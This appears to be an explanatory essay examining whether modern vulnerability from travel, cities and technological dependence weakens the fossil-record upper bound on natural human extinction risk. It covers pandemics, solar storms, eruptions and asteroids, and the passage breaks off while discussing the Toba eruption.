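# Does modern vulnerability undercut the fossil-record bound on natural extinction risk?

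## How does past survival limit the risk of natural extinction?

Natural extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out because of hazards that people do not create, such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. Nobody can measure it directly, because *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct. But the species has survived for at least 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if nature had posed a serious threat to it every century. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record to calculate an upper limit, the survival bound, on the extinction rate (the chance per year that the species dies out) from all natural causes combined.

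The bound is a main reason for ranking natural risk far below anthropogenic risk, the chance of catastrophe from things people make, such as nuclear weapons or advanced AI. Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that anthropogenic risk overtook natural risk with the first atomic bomb. In a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the book, also titled *The Precipice* (2020), he put natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 over the next hundred years. His figure for AI is 1 in 10, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) report in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field that still cites the survival bound.

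But the people in that survival record mostly foraged in small groups. People today fly between continents, crowd into cities and depend on electricity grids, so the record may not apply to them.

### From years survived to a yearly rate

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors use humanity's survival record instead of adding up the risks from individual hazards, such as asteroids and eruptions, because any list of hazards may leave something out. For example, Ord told the Future of Life Institute that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids had made craters on the Earth's surface. The survival record covers even undiscovered hazards, since those too could have caused extinction at any time in the past 200,000 years.

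Suppose the extinction rate is a constant, μ. Fossil data suggest that this is a good approximation for a wide variety of animal groups. The chance of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt), so small risks add up quickly. In a 2020 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord said that if the risk were 1% per century, humanity would have had almost no chance of lasting 2,000 centuries. The chance would be about 2 in a billion.

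Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use relative likelihood to reason from humanity's survival to the extinction rate. They compare how probable 200,000 years of survival is under a given annual rate, μ, with how probable it is under a rate near zero. (Their comparison rate is 1 in 100 million a year, which makes survival almost certain.) Setting e^(−200,000μ) equal to 0.1 gives μ = 2.303/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. A species facing that risk would have one chance in ten of lasting as long as humanity has, so they are modestly confident that the true rate is lower. A relative likelihood of one in a million gives μ = 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year, and they are nearly certain that the true rate is below that.

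Both figures depend on when humanity began. The 200,000-year estimate is based on fossils from Ethiopia. A Moroccan fossil, which may have a more primitive braincase, would move the start back to 315,000 years ago. One could also count from the split with the Neanderthals or from the emergence of the genus *Homo*.

| Starting point | Years survived | Ceiling at relative likelihood 0.1 | Ceiling at relative likelihood one in a million |
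|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year (0.1% a century) | 1 in 14,000 a year (0.7% a century) |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 a year (0.07% a century) | 1 in 23,000 a year (0.4% a century) |
| Neanderthal split | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 a year (0.04% a century) | 1 in 43,000 a year (0.2% a century) |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 a year (0.01% a century) | 1 in 140,000 a year (0.07% a century) |

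ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the figure of 1 in 870,000, which calls for some suspicion because it limits the extinction rate of the whole genus. *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis* both died out while the genus survived, so the shorter records are probably better for bounding the extinction risk of *Homo sapiens* in particular.

A relative likelihood of 0.1 also does not mean a 10% chance that the true rate is that high. As Thomas (2024) points out in a footnote to *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, someone who strongly expected a high rate beforehand could still expect one after seeing the same record.

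Ord usually quotes rounder numbers. In *Will we cause our own extinction?* (2015), he put the total risk from natural causes below 1% per century and probably below 0.1%, which is consistent with the ceilings based on 200,000 years of survival. He told 80,000 Hours that the risk was less than 1 in 2,000 per century, which is one divided by the number of centuries survived. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, the chance of surviving the whole record is e^(−1), about 37%, so survival does not strongly rule out that rate. The figure is closer to a rough central guess than to a ceiling.

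Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, criticises how others use the bound but accepts this kind of calculation. Baum uses a different rule for events that have never happened, one divided by three times the number of years, and gets roughly 2 in a million a year. For Baum, the choice of formula hardly matters, and the disagreement is about whether the rate has stayed constant.

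### The problem of lucky survivors

An older objection is that survivorship bias distorts this record, because only species that have survived can examine their own past. If a species takes 200,000 years to produce anyone who can date a fossil, then everyone who dates fossils will find that their species has survived at least 200,000 years, however dangerous their world is.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could weaken the bound. They added a second event to the model, the arrival of observers able to study their species' past, and recalculated the likelihoods given that it came before extinction. In the four versions they tried, this event had a constant chance of happening each year, had a chance that rose over time, required several steps in sequence, or came after a fixed wait.

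If the chance of extinction is the same each year, the bounds barely change. Even if observers would normally take billions of years to appear, the bound of 1 in 87,000 loosens only to about 1 in 53,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that produce observers do so quickly. For example, if the extinction rate is 1 in 1,000 a year and observers normally take a million years to appear, the few species that survive to produce them take about 1,000 years on average, so their observers look back on a much shorter record than humanity's.

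This defence fails if observers are very unlikely to arise early. With a fixed wait of τ years, the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)), so when τ is close to 200,000 the record carries almost no information. The versions with a rising chance or several steps approach the same result under extreme settings. The three researchers consider such settings implausible. For a 200,000-year record to be typical at their strictest upper bound, the chance of observers arising within the first 10,000 years would have to be below one in a trillion. Human development does not seem to have followed such a fixed schedule. Art and advanced tools appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

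Thomas thinks the correction was unnecessary. The adjusted formula treats the arrival of observers as given and counts only the further evidence from 200,000 years of survival. But a species has to survive to produce observers, so their arrival is already evidence of a low extinction rate. If we include all the evidence (humanity has survived and has produced observers), the likelihood is the original e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that a surviving species produces observers within 200,000 years. That chance does not depend on μ, so it cancels when we compare two rates, and the uncorrected bounds still hold.

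Thomas concedes that the part of the case about how people should reason from facts about who they are will stay controversial. Ord told 80,000 Hours that some theories in this area would create challenges for parts of his book. But to seriously weaken the bound, a critic would have to both reject Thomas's argument and believe in the nearly fixed wait.

### Other species and past catastrophes

A second way to check the bound for bias is to compare it with the records of other species. Whether other mammals survived had little effect on whether humans would be around to study fossils, so data on those mammals should be less affected by survivorship bias.

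Extinction rates for mammals and hominins, and the rate of mass extinctions, all fall well below the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year. Among the estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect, the highest typical rate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for any one species. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. The past 541 million years contain five major mass extinctions, and even a more generous count of 18 gives only one every 30 million years. The top mammal rate is slightly above the 1 in 870,000 ceiling for the genus *Homo*, which is another reason not to rely on that ceiling.

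These numbers would be the same even if people have become easier to kill in the past century, so they don't help with a worry about modern conditions. Extinct mammals and early humans had no supply chains or power stations to lose. Their extinction rates reflect what natural hazards did to creatures living directly off the land around them, and the mass-extinction count indicates how often the planet suffers a shock big enough to kill a large share of all species.

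### Constant or falling risk

Risk researchers commonly split a disaster into the hazard (the dangerous event), the exposure (the people it reaches) and the vulnerability (how badly it harms them). Baum applies this scheme to natural catastrophes. An extinction rate depends on all three. Baum grants that natural hazards have probably stayed about the same over human history, since it would be an odd coincidence for them to intensify just as civilisation appeared. The same can't be assumed of exposure and vulnerability, because the population has changed so much.

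Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that their bounds cover only risks that have stayed level or fallen since our species began. They give examples that might not qualify, such as a disease spread by modern travel, or a minor asteroid impact that a government mistakes for a nuclear attack. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that the risk need only be "expectably constant", meaning it may fluctuate as long as nobody has good reason to think it is rising. He excludes pandemics from the natural category because they don't meet this condition.

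Ord believes humanity has become less vulnerable to the remaining hazards. He told 80,000 Hours that people lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years, when a disaster that wrecked that continent's climate might have killed them all. People now live on many continents, grow many more kinds of crop and have technology that their ancestors lacked. If he is right, the bound still holds, with a margin. But this judgement about modern vulnerability cannot be derived from the survival record.

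The mathematics makes the limitation plain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also give a version of the model in which the rate varies. Write μ(s) for the rate at time s. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−Θt), where

Θ = (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ μ(s) ds

is the average rate over the whole record. The ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year applies to that average. The order of the safe and dangerous years makes no difference to it, so a very long quiet period can hide a short dangerous one at the end.

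If the modern world began around 1950, it has lasted about 76 years. Setting the chance of surviving those years at 10%, or e^(−76μ) = 0.1, gives a ceiling of about 3% a year, some 2,600 times higher than the ceiling from the full record. A species facing 3% a year would have about a 95% chance of dying out within a century. Including the earlier 199,924 years does not lower the modern ceiling, because a rate of zero until 1950 and 3% a year since would average 1 in 87,000 a year over the whole record, which matches the full-record ceiling. A smaller rise would be hard to detect, since at 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity would have had a 93% chance of surviving from 1950 to the present.

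A short survival record gives only a loose upper bound on the extinction rate, whatever the true rate is, so a high bound is not evidence that the modern rate is high. The same caution applies to nuclear weapons. Baum applies the one-third rule to 77 years without extinction and gets about 4 in 1,000 a year, a figure that is high mainly because the weapons are so recent.

The bound also applies only to extinction. Baum points out that civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, so most of the record has no bearing on collapse, in which people survive but civilisation loses most of its technology and organisation. Today's global civilisation is far younger still. Even if we assume that no natural hazard has caused a worldwide collapse in the past 10,000 years, that record can only limit the annual risk to below about 1 in 4,300, at a relative likelihood of 0.1.

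The frequency of natural events also limits the risk, because a type of event cannot wipe people out more often than it happens, however fragile they become. In the figures that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gather, asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years. Even if every such impact were certain to end humanity, the resulting extinction rate would be below every upper limit in the table. The limit for large eruptions is less certain. One estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about every 17,000 years, but an older estimate is every 1.1 million years. If the shorter interval is right, humanity survived about a dozen of them during the 200,000-year record. If each one were fatal to humanity today, they alone would bring an extinction risk of about 0.6% per century. So for hazards whose frequency people do not affect,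 modern vulnerability could greatly raise the extinction rate only if smaller, more common events that earlier humans survived could now end humanity.

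## Do travel, cities and contact with animals make pandemics an exception?

Infectious disease is the most obvious hazard that earlier humans survived but that could do far more harm today. David Manheim argued in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* (2018) that the chance of a very large natural pandemic is more uncertain than history suggests. In his view, earlier analysts who inferred that such pandemics must be rare because almost none had happened overlooked changes in the risk over time and biases in the historical record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite the paper to support their caveat that modern travel could carry a once-local disease much further.

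### Outbreaks that left no trace

For most of the past 200,000 years, people lived in small, scattered groups. Suppose a new pathogen jumped from an animal to a hunter and killed the hunter's whole band of 50 within a month. If the band met nobody else in that time, the pathogen died out too, and archaeologists today would have no way of knowing. Thousands of these local outbreaks could have happened without bringing the species close to extinction. If the same pathogen infected someone near an international airport now, it might reach most of the world, so humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about what such an outbreak would do today.

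Written history doesn't fill the gap. It covers only a few thousand years, and it probably includes too few of the worst epidemics, because groups that disease wiped out left no one to record what happened. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues corrected for survivorship bias among species, but their correction doesn't address this bias among communities.

Other mammals offer limited reassurance. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of high estimates of extinction risk, argues in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) that disease rarely causes extinction. He notes that there is only one confirmed case of disease driving a mammal species extinct, a rat on Christmas Island. But most wild mammals live in separate populations, with no aircraft to carry infections between them. The rat lived in one small, remote place, where a single outbreak could reach the whole species.

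Still, a disease can wipe out a band much more easily than a species. A disease that killed 90% of a band of 50 would leave five people, who might not be able to feed themselves. The same death rate worldwide would leave about 800 million. Even a complete list of the bands lost to disease would therefore overstate the danger to humanity today.

### Ord's concession

Ord told 80,000 Hours that human activity may both start more pandemics and spread them further, which is why he excludes even naturally arising ones from natural risk. He called this a convenient place to draw the line, because the natural category then contains only the risks that the survival bound covers. This is consistent, but it means the bound holds for "natural risk" partly by definition, since the hazard most likely to violate it is in another category.

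In *Why we need worst-case thinking to prevent pandemics* (2020), an extract from *The Precipice* in the Guardian, Ord describes three ways in which the danger may have grown:

- **More spillover.** Diseases have more chances to cross from animals to people, which epidemiologists call spillover. The human population is about a thousand times larger than it was for most of history, and farms keep vast numbers of animals in unhealthy conditions close to people.
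- **Faster and wider spread.** In dense cities each sick person can infect more people, and modern transport carries infections across the world.
- **Fewer isolated groups.** Separate populations used to give an outbreak a natural stopping point.

Ord also lists protections against pandemics: people are healthier and have better sanitation, medicines and scientific understanding of disease, and public health bodies can coordinate a response across borders. Humans also live in an unusually wide range of places, so a pathogen would have to reach uncontacted tribes, Antarctic researchers and nuclear submarine crews to kill everyone. He finds it hard to know whether the overall risk has risen or fallen, and he regards this uncertainty as bad news because people used to have a powerful argument that the risk was tiny.

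### The dispute over spillover

Many public health bodies treat rising spillover as an established fact. The National Academy of Medicine's *Pandemic Risk Assessment and its Intersection with Climate Change* refers to the "increasing frequency and severity" of outbreaks and names climate change, new uses of land, urbanisation and global connections as causes. The World Bank wrote in 2022 that the potential for diseases to emerge had "increased exponentially".

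*Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* (Bell, von Agris and colleagues, 2025) traced the citations behind claims like these and found that many did not support them. For example, a 2020 article in *Science* stated that two new viruses a year had spilled over into humans for a century. That figure came from a count of virus discoveries, which depends heavily on how hard scientists looked. Discoveries of viruses carried by insects and ticks sped up when the Rockefeller Foundation paid for searches in Africa and Asia, then slowed as the programme wound down. An influential 2019 paper claimed that diseases were emerging at an unprecedented rate, but it cited a study of past outbreaks in which emergence peaked in the 1980s, during the spread of HIV, and had declined by 2004, when the data ended.

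Bell and colleagues make a good case that official reports overstate the evidence, but they do not show that spillover has stayed level, since poor data on past outbreaks could hide a real rise as well as create a false one. The dispute is mostly about recent decades, while Manheim compares the modern world with all of human history. Even if each person's yearly chance of catching a new animal disease had never changed, a population a thousand times larger would have a thousand times as many first infections.

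One of their examples fits Manheim's argument. They suggest that Ebola may have infected people for as long as humans have hunted in African forests. If so, many early outbreaks probably ended before they could spread far, and nobody recorded them. But modern travel has not made Ebola a threat to the human species. The largest outbreak, in 2014–15, killed fewer than 12,000 people, about as many as tuberculosis kills in four days.

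### Travel, immunity and isolation

Travel spreads immunity as well as disease. Robin Thompson, a mathematical epidemiologist at Oxford, and colleagues modelled an outbreak of a mild strain followed by an outbreak of a related, more dangerous one. People who caught the mild strain gained some protection against the second, an effect called cross-immunity. When people travelled often between populations, the mild strain had usually spread everywhere first, which made a major epidemic of the dangerous strain less likely. According to Big Think's *Increased air travel may decrease the chances of a global pandemic*, the researchers think this may help explain why no pandemic in the century after 1918 was as severe as that year's influenza. They give the mild 2009 flu pandemic as an example. They describe their model as about as simple as it could be.

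The benefit depends on people having had earlier exposure to a related disease. In The Daily Beast's *Stuck on a Plane Beside a Sick Person*, Thompson says that for pathogens unlike any seen previously, frequent air travel has "almost certainly" increased the chance of a devastating pandemic. *The effect of the definition of 'pandemic' on quantitative assessments of infectious disease outbreak risk* notes that people are less likely to have partial immunity to a newly emerged pathogen than to an established one such as influenza. So travel gives the least protection against new diseases, the kind that would worry Manheim most.

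To find out whether less travel before a pandemic would reduce the harm, Michael Clemens and Thomas Ginn compared the predictions of a standard epidemic model with data from the influenza pandemics of 1889, 1918, 1957 and 2009 (*Global Mobility and the Threat of Pandemics*, 2020). In the model, less travel beforehand makes the disease arrive slightly later but hardly reduces the harm. Halving international travel would delay a pandemic by only one or two weeks, according to the Center for Global Development's press release *New Research* (2020). The findings are useful for travel policy but have little bearing on the survival bound, because a world with half of today's travel would still be far more connected than a world of foraging bands, and even the pandemic of 1889 spread in an age of railways and steamships.

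Isolation also makes people more vulnerable to a new disease when it finally arrives, because they have no immunity to it. *Population isolation predicts the severity of historical human epidemics* extends to humans a pattern already known in many other species, in which isolated populations suffer worse epidemics. Penman, Gupta and Shanks (2016), in *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century*, used mathematical models to study why so many Pacific islanders died after first contact with outsiders, and why later epidemics were much less deadly. The change was probably too fast for genetic evolution to explain. They propose that isolation had left the islanders without immunity, and that death rates fell once the diseases became established and many people had already had them.

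The Conversation's *Villages wiped out* describes how a sick boy brought measles to the Yanomami people of southern Venezuela in 1968. Within three months the virus had reached 15 villages. Up to 70% of people there fell ill, and 10–18% of those infected died. The highest of these figures would mean that about one in eight villagers died.

The worst known case followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas in 1492. *Emergence of epidemic diseases* reports that the indigenous population fell by 90% in the century after smallpox and measles arrived. Ord says that because nobody knows how many people lived there beforehand, a loss of more than 90% cannot be ruled out, but the true figure could be much lower. Deaths from disease are also hard to separate from those caused by war and occupation.

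Contact between distant peoples caused the disaster, but it was so deadly because they had been apart for thousands of years. No two large populations are that separate today, so measles or smallpox could not kill on the same scale in a population that already had immunity. If an entirely new pathogen emerged, however, everyone would lack immunity, as the Pacific islanders did, and far fewer people would be isolated enough to escape it. The loss of isolation therefore probably makes familiar diseases less dangerous and new ones more dangerous.

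### Why frequent pandemics need not threaten extinction

Large pandemics are fairly common. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) put the chance of one as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3% a year. If that chance stayed constant, the probability of at least one in a century would be about 87–95%. They also estimate that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, though the number will vary enormously from year to year. *Global health 2050* explains that their method uses historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of possible pandemics, including how each one starts and spreads.

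REPPARE, a University of Leeds project, criticises these estimates in *When models and reality clash* (2024), which questions the use of COVID-19 as evidence of natural pandemic risk and calls for realistic limits on how many people a simulated pandemic can kill. But the historical record also points to a substantial risk. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* reports an estimate that the yearly chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 ranged from 0.3% to 1.9% over the period studied. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Can a pandemic cause human extinction*, used records of epidemics since 1900 to calculate an average of 2.28 million deaths a year, scaled to the 2021 population, which is close to the simulated figure.

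These numbers describe how often pandemics kill millions of people, not the risk of extinction, which would mean more than 8 billion deaths. Ord's figures for the worst pandemics in history show how large the gap is.

| Pandemic | Share of the world's people killed |
|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian, from 541 | About 3% |
| Black Death, from 1347 | 5–14% |
| Disease and invasion in the Americas, in the century after 1492 | Perhaps as much as 10% |
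| Influenza, from 1918 | 3–6% |

The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans, but European civilisation did not collapse. The 1918 influenza infected about a third of humanity and had little visible effect on the world's development.

A pathogen would have to be both extremely deadly and extremely contagious to do much worse. The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed an estimated 60% of the people it infected, but when Ord was writing it could not spread from person to person. Even if a virus with that death rate infected everyone on Earth, more than 3 billion people would survive the infection. Ord also told 80,000 Hours that natural selection favours pathogens that spread well, and that killing the host helps a pathogen only if it aids the spread. A pathogen that could kill everyone is therefore unlikely to evolve, though it is possible.

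Extending the historical pattern of death tolls to 100% would therefore be a mistake, because the last million people would be harder to infect and kill than the first million. They would include people in the most remote places and those with the strongest natural resistance. However, a disease could cause extinction without killing everyone directly if the survivors were too few or too scattered to recover.

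Experts have also judged a natural pandemic much less likely to cause extinction than to kill a billion people. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median estimates were a 5% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100 and a 0.05% chance that one would cause human extinction. These are guesses by people who chose to attend such a conference, so the hundredfold gap between the estimates is more informative than either number.

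### Where does 1 in 10,000 come from?

Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, counting extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. When 80,000 Hours asked why this was so far below the figure for engineered pandemics, he began with the survival record, which he said meant that total natural risk could not be much higher than about 1 in 10,000 per century. He acknowledged that this argument "doesn't quite apply" to pandemics, but after weighing the new dangers against the new protections, he judged that the risk was still in roughly the same range. His estimate therefore still relies on the bound from the survival record.

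This can be consistent, because the old rate can be a reasonable starting point even if it is no longer a ceiling, as long as one considers how much conditions have changed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do this with an amplification factor, the number by which modern conditions would have to multiply a natural risk to bring it to a stated level. They calculate that the factor would have to exceed 14 under their loosest ceiling, and 870 under their strictest, for natural disease to pose more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per year. Ord makes a similar calculation in a passage that Thorstad quotes from *The Precipice*. If the past risk was below 1 in 2,000 per century, it would have to grow at least 20-fold to reach 1%, which Ord considers unlikely.

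But the starting numbers are less certain than they seem, because the survival record does not rule out a past risk somewhat above 1 in 2,000 per century. If the past risk was at the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 1 in 870 per century, a ninefold increase would raise it to 1%. The limit of 1 in 10,000 per century that Ord gave in the interview is close only to the less reliable ceiling for the whole genus *Homo*.

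Manheim's argument also casts doubt on the idea that a large increase in risk is unlikely. If isolation kept past outbreaks local, disease would have added almost nothing to the extinction rate, however many dangerous pathogens existed. Connecting the world could then multiply the risk many times over by removing the main thing that had kept it low. The risk might still be tiny, depending on how often nature produces pathogens that are both highly contagious and almost always fatal. Humanity's survival in scattered groups is weak evidence about how often that happens.

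The survival record is even less helpful for the rest of Ord's estimate. In the passage Thorstad quotes, Ord says that most of the remaining existential risk from natural pandemics comes from a worldwide collapse from which the survivors never recover. The survival bound does not cover collapse.

Thorstad thinks Ord has given almost no evidence for a figure even as high as 1 in 10,000. That sounds low, but it still needs an argument, because some probabilities are far smaller, such as 1 in 10 billion. He argues that past pandemics show civilisation to be surprisingly resilient, and that modern public health has made it more so. He cites an estimate that simple measures, such as restrictions on movement in Wuhan and the surrounding province, may have cut COVID-19 cases there by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. Saying that most of the risk comes from collapse doesn't support Ord's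 figure unless he also shows that collapse poses that much risk.

Thorstad also doubts that anyone believes 10,000 repeats of the COVID-19 pandemic would include even one existential catastrophe. A commenter on the post objected that COVID-19 killed far fewer than 5% of those it infected, and that the relevant question is how many of 10,000 different natural pandemics would kill more than 50% or 90%.

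The reader is right about the comparison, but nobody knows whether travel, cities and contact with animals make pandemics an exception. If two or three pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 happen each century, Ord's estimate implies that about one in 20,000 to 30,000 of them would end in existential catastrophe. Checking that rate directly would take roughly a million years of records from a world as connected as today's. A much lower estimate would be just as hard to check.

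## Does dependence on technology make eruptions, asteroids and solar storms deadlier?

Eruptions, asteroid impacts and solar storms do not spread from person to person, and people have almost no effect on how often they happen. If these hazards have become more dangerous, each event must now do more harm. Baum thinks that may well be so, because people now depend on power grids, container ships and supermarkets. A disaster that wrecks those systems could harm people it never touches directly.

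### New ways for old hazards to do harm

Solar storms are the clearest example of a natural hazard that technology has made more harmful. In a solar storm, a burst of energy and charged material from the Sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which can damage power grids and satellites. For most of human history, these storms harmed nobody. Even the Carrington event of 1859, one of the two strongest storms directly observed, mainly disrupted telegraphs. According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, a storm about a third as powerful cut off electricity to more than 6 million people in Quebec for nine hours in 1989.

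Experts disagree about what a storm like the Carrington event would do now. The same survey cites one estimate that 130 million Americans could lose power for months or years, because the storm might ruin more than 200 large transformers. A report for the insurance market Lloyd's gives a worst case of 20–40 million people without power for five months. Other studies argue that the grid would probably shut down for a short time, with little lasting damage. Baum observes that existing research does not suggest that civilisation would collapse, though nobody has examined the question directly. Researchers have paid less attention to stronger storms, such as those of 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE.

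Volcanoes can cause disruption out of proportion to their size. In 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull grounded flights across northern Europe, although it threw out only about one two-thousandth of the trillion tonnes of material that would make an eruption a super-eruption. Baum cites research that identifies seven places where an eruption could do unusual damage to the world economy, including the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping route, and Taiwan, a major maker of computer chips. Mani, Erwin and Johnson claim more generally, in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, that such risks have grown with "the increasing complexity of human societies". But a chip shortage would have to set off many further failures before it killed large numbers of people, and Baum accepts that the effects are deeply uncertain.

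A small asteroid could do far more harm if a government mistook it for an attack. Asteroids that explode with the force of a nuclear weapon hit the Earth every few years or decades. Baum counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an impact prompted some kind of military reaction, or about 25 a century. If, purely for illustration, each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a nuclear war, and one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity (a figure Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use as an example), the extinction risk would be 25 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 400,000 per century. For the risk to reach 1 in 10,000 per century, each incident would need a 1 in 250 chance of starting a war. Seven incidents without a war are too few to rule that out. However, nearly all the danger in this scenario comes from the weapons rather than the asteroid.

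Baum's most direct route to extinction is a hypothetical future in which nobody is a subsistence farmer (someone who grows food for their own family) and a disaster leaves subsistence farming as the only way to survive. The survivors would starve unless they learned to farm in time. Early humans never faced this problem, since they all lived by finding their own food. Today's population doesn't match the scenario either, because many millions of people still grow much of what they eat, though some of them rely on bought seed and fertiliser.

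### Ord's reply

Toby Ord says of natural hazards in an 80,000 Hours interview, "If anything's changed, it's that we're more robust against them" (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*).

Ord and Baum are partly talking about different outcomes. One of Ord's reasons for confidence is that people live on many continents. This protects the species, because a disaster has to reach everyone to cause extinction, but it does less to protect a global economy that relies on a few shipping routes and chip factories. Baum grants that such changes may have lowered the risk from some disasters. Ord's reasons seem stronger for extinction and Baum's for collapse.

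Ord also doubts that combinations of disasters add much risk. If two unrelated disasters each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. He was discussing climate change and pandemics, and his example was a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming that would make another disaster ten times as likely. On average, the other disaster would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times as likely as before, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 would rise only to about 1 in 7,000.

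This reasoning works less well when one disaster causes the other, as in many of Baum's scenarios. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with American early-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. Baum also considers a future in which people cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If a pandemic or a solar storm stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise rapidly while people were still struggling with the first disaster.

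In such cases, the chance of both disasters is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance that it triggers the second. The first disaster could make the second far more likely than usual. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the argument would need correlations of this kind, and that he was open to seeing the scariest examples people could construct. Baum describes several but does not estimate their probabilities, so it is unclear whether they answer Ord's doubt.

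### How often the hazards strike

A hazard cannot cause extinction more often than it strikes, so the rarest hazards pose little risk however fragile people have become.

The estimate of one super-eruption every 17,000 years (95% interval 5,200 to 48,000 years) comes from *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, by Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018). They used a database covering the past 100,000 years. Because the database misses many older eruptions, they counted the smaller ones only in recent periods for which the record looked complete, then modelled how frequency falls as size increases.

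The older estimate of one eruption every 1.1 million years looks much too long. Baum lists four eruptions at or above the threshold in the past 100,000 years. If the older estimate were right and used the same threshold, the chance of at least four in that time would be about 3 in a million.

Smaller eruptions are more common. In *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years* (2023), Wolff, Burke and colleagues used sulphate in an Antarctic ice core to count 75 eruptions of about magnitude 7 or more, an average of one every 2,700 years. A magnitude 7 eruption ejects a tenth as much material as one of magnitude 8, the threshold for a super-eruption.

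The table lists upper limits on extinction risk derived from these frequencies. The asteroid and exploding-star figures come from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, and the solar storm range comes from Baum.

| Event | Average interval | Ceiling on extinction risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Solar storm on the Carrington scale | 100–500 years | 18–63% |
| Eruption of about magnitude 7 or more | 2,700 years | 3.7% |
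| Super-eruption | 17,000 years | 0.6% |
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 0.02% |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 0.002% |
| Nearby supernova (exploding star) | 100 million years | 0.0001% |
| Gamma-ray burst (a narrow, intense beam of radiation from deep space) | 170 million years | 0.00006% |

The ceiling on the risk from large asteroids is low even if every impact would be fatal, and technology has lowered it further. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that astronomers had found about 95% of the asteroids between 1 and 10 km across, and Baum reports that no known object is on course to hit the Earth. If the undiscovered 5% are as likely to hit as the others seemed before they were found, the ceiling for the coming century falls from 0.02% to about 0.001%. Comets are harder to find and deflect, and Ord says the largest ones are about as likely to hit as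 the largest asteroids.

Baum thinks humanity would have no hope of surviving a nearby stellar explosion. Ord describes the main danger as damage to the ozone layer, which would let in more ultraviolet light, and suggests that people might cope by staying indoors and wearing protective suits. Their disagreement matters little because the risk is at most one in a million per century.

The estimated frequency of super-eruptions, 1 in 17,000 a year, is slightly below the loosest ceiling on extinction risk from the survival record, 1 in 14,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that it is above that ceiling, and the 95% interval is wide enough that the true frequency could be on either side. A higher frequency wouldn't contradict the ceiling, because it would only mean that some super-eruptions leave survivors.

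For solar storms on the Carrington scale, the ceiling on extinction risk is too high to be useful. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* cites one lower estimate of their frequency that would still allow a risk of about 5% per century. A better reason to doubt that these storms could cause extinction is that they damage equipment, not bodies. More than a billion people lived through the 1859 storm, almost all of them without electricity. A storm today could end humanity only if the resulting breakdown also killed people who live without a power grid. Baum cites a proposal that a far larger "superflare" could harm living things directly by destroying ozone, but the Sun might produce one only once in 20 million years, if it can produce one at all.

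### Surviving Toba

Humanity has probably survived about twelve super-eruptions. Ord points out that humanity may have survived natural hazards because they were rare or because people were resilient. Super-eruptions were not rare over humanity's existence, so they must usually have left survivors. If each one had a chance q of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all twelve would be (1 − q)¹². That is 10% when q is about 17%, and one in a million when q is about 68%. The record is therefore fairly strong evidence that a super-eruption had less than about a one in six chance of wiping out early humans.

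This calculation can't show how many people each eruption killed. An eruption that killed 90% of humanity would count as a survival, just like one that killed nobody.

The best evidence on that comes from Toba, an Indonesian volcano that erupted about 74,000 years ago and released about ten times as much material as the smallest super-eruption. Large eruptions threaten distant people mainly by cooling the climate. Their sulphur gas forms droplets too high in the atmosphere for rain to wash out, and these block sunlight for months or years. An early theory held that Toba nearly wiped out humanity, and one climate model put the global cooling at 8–17°C.

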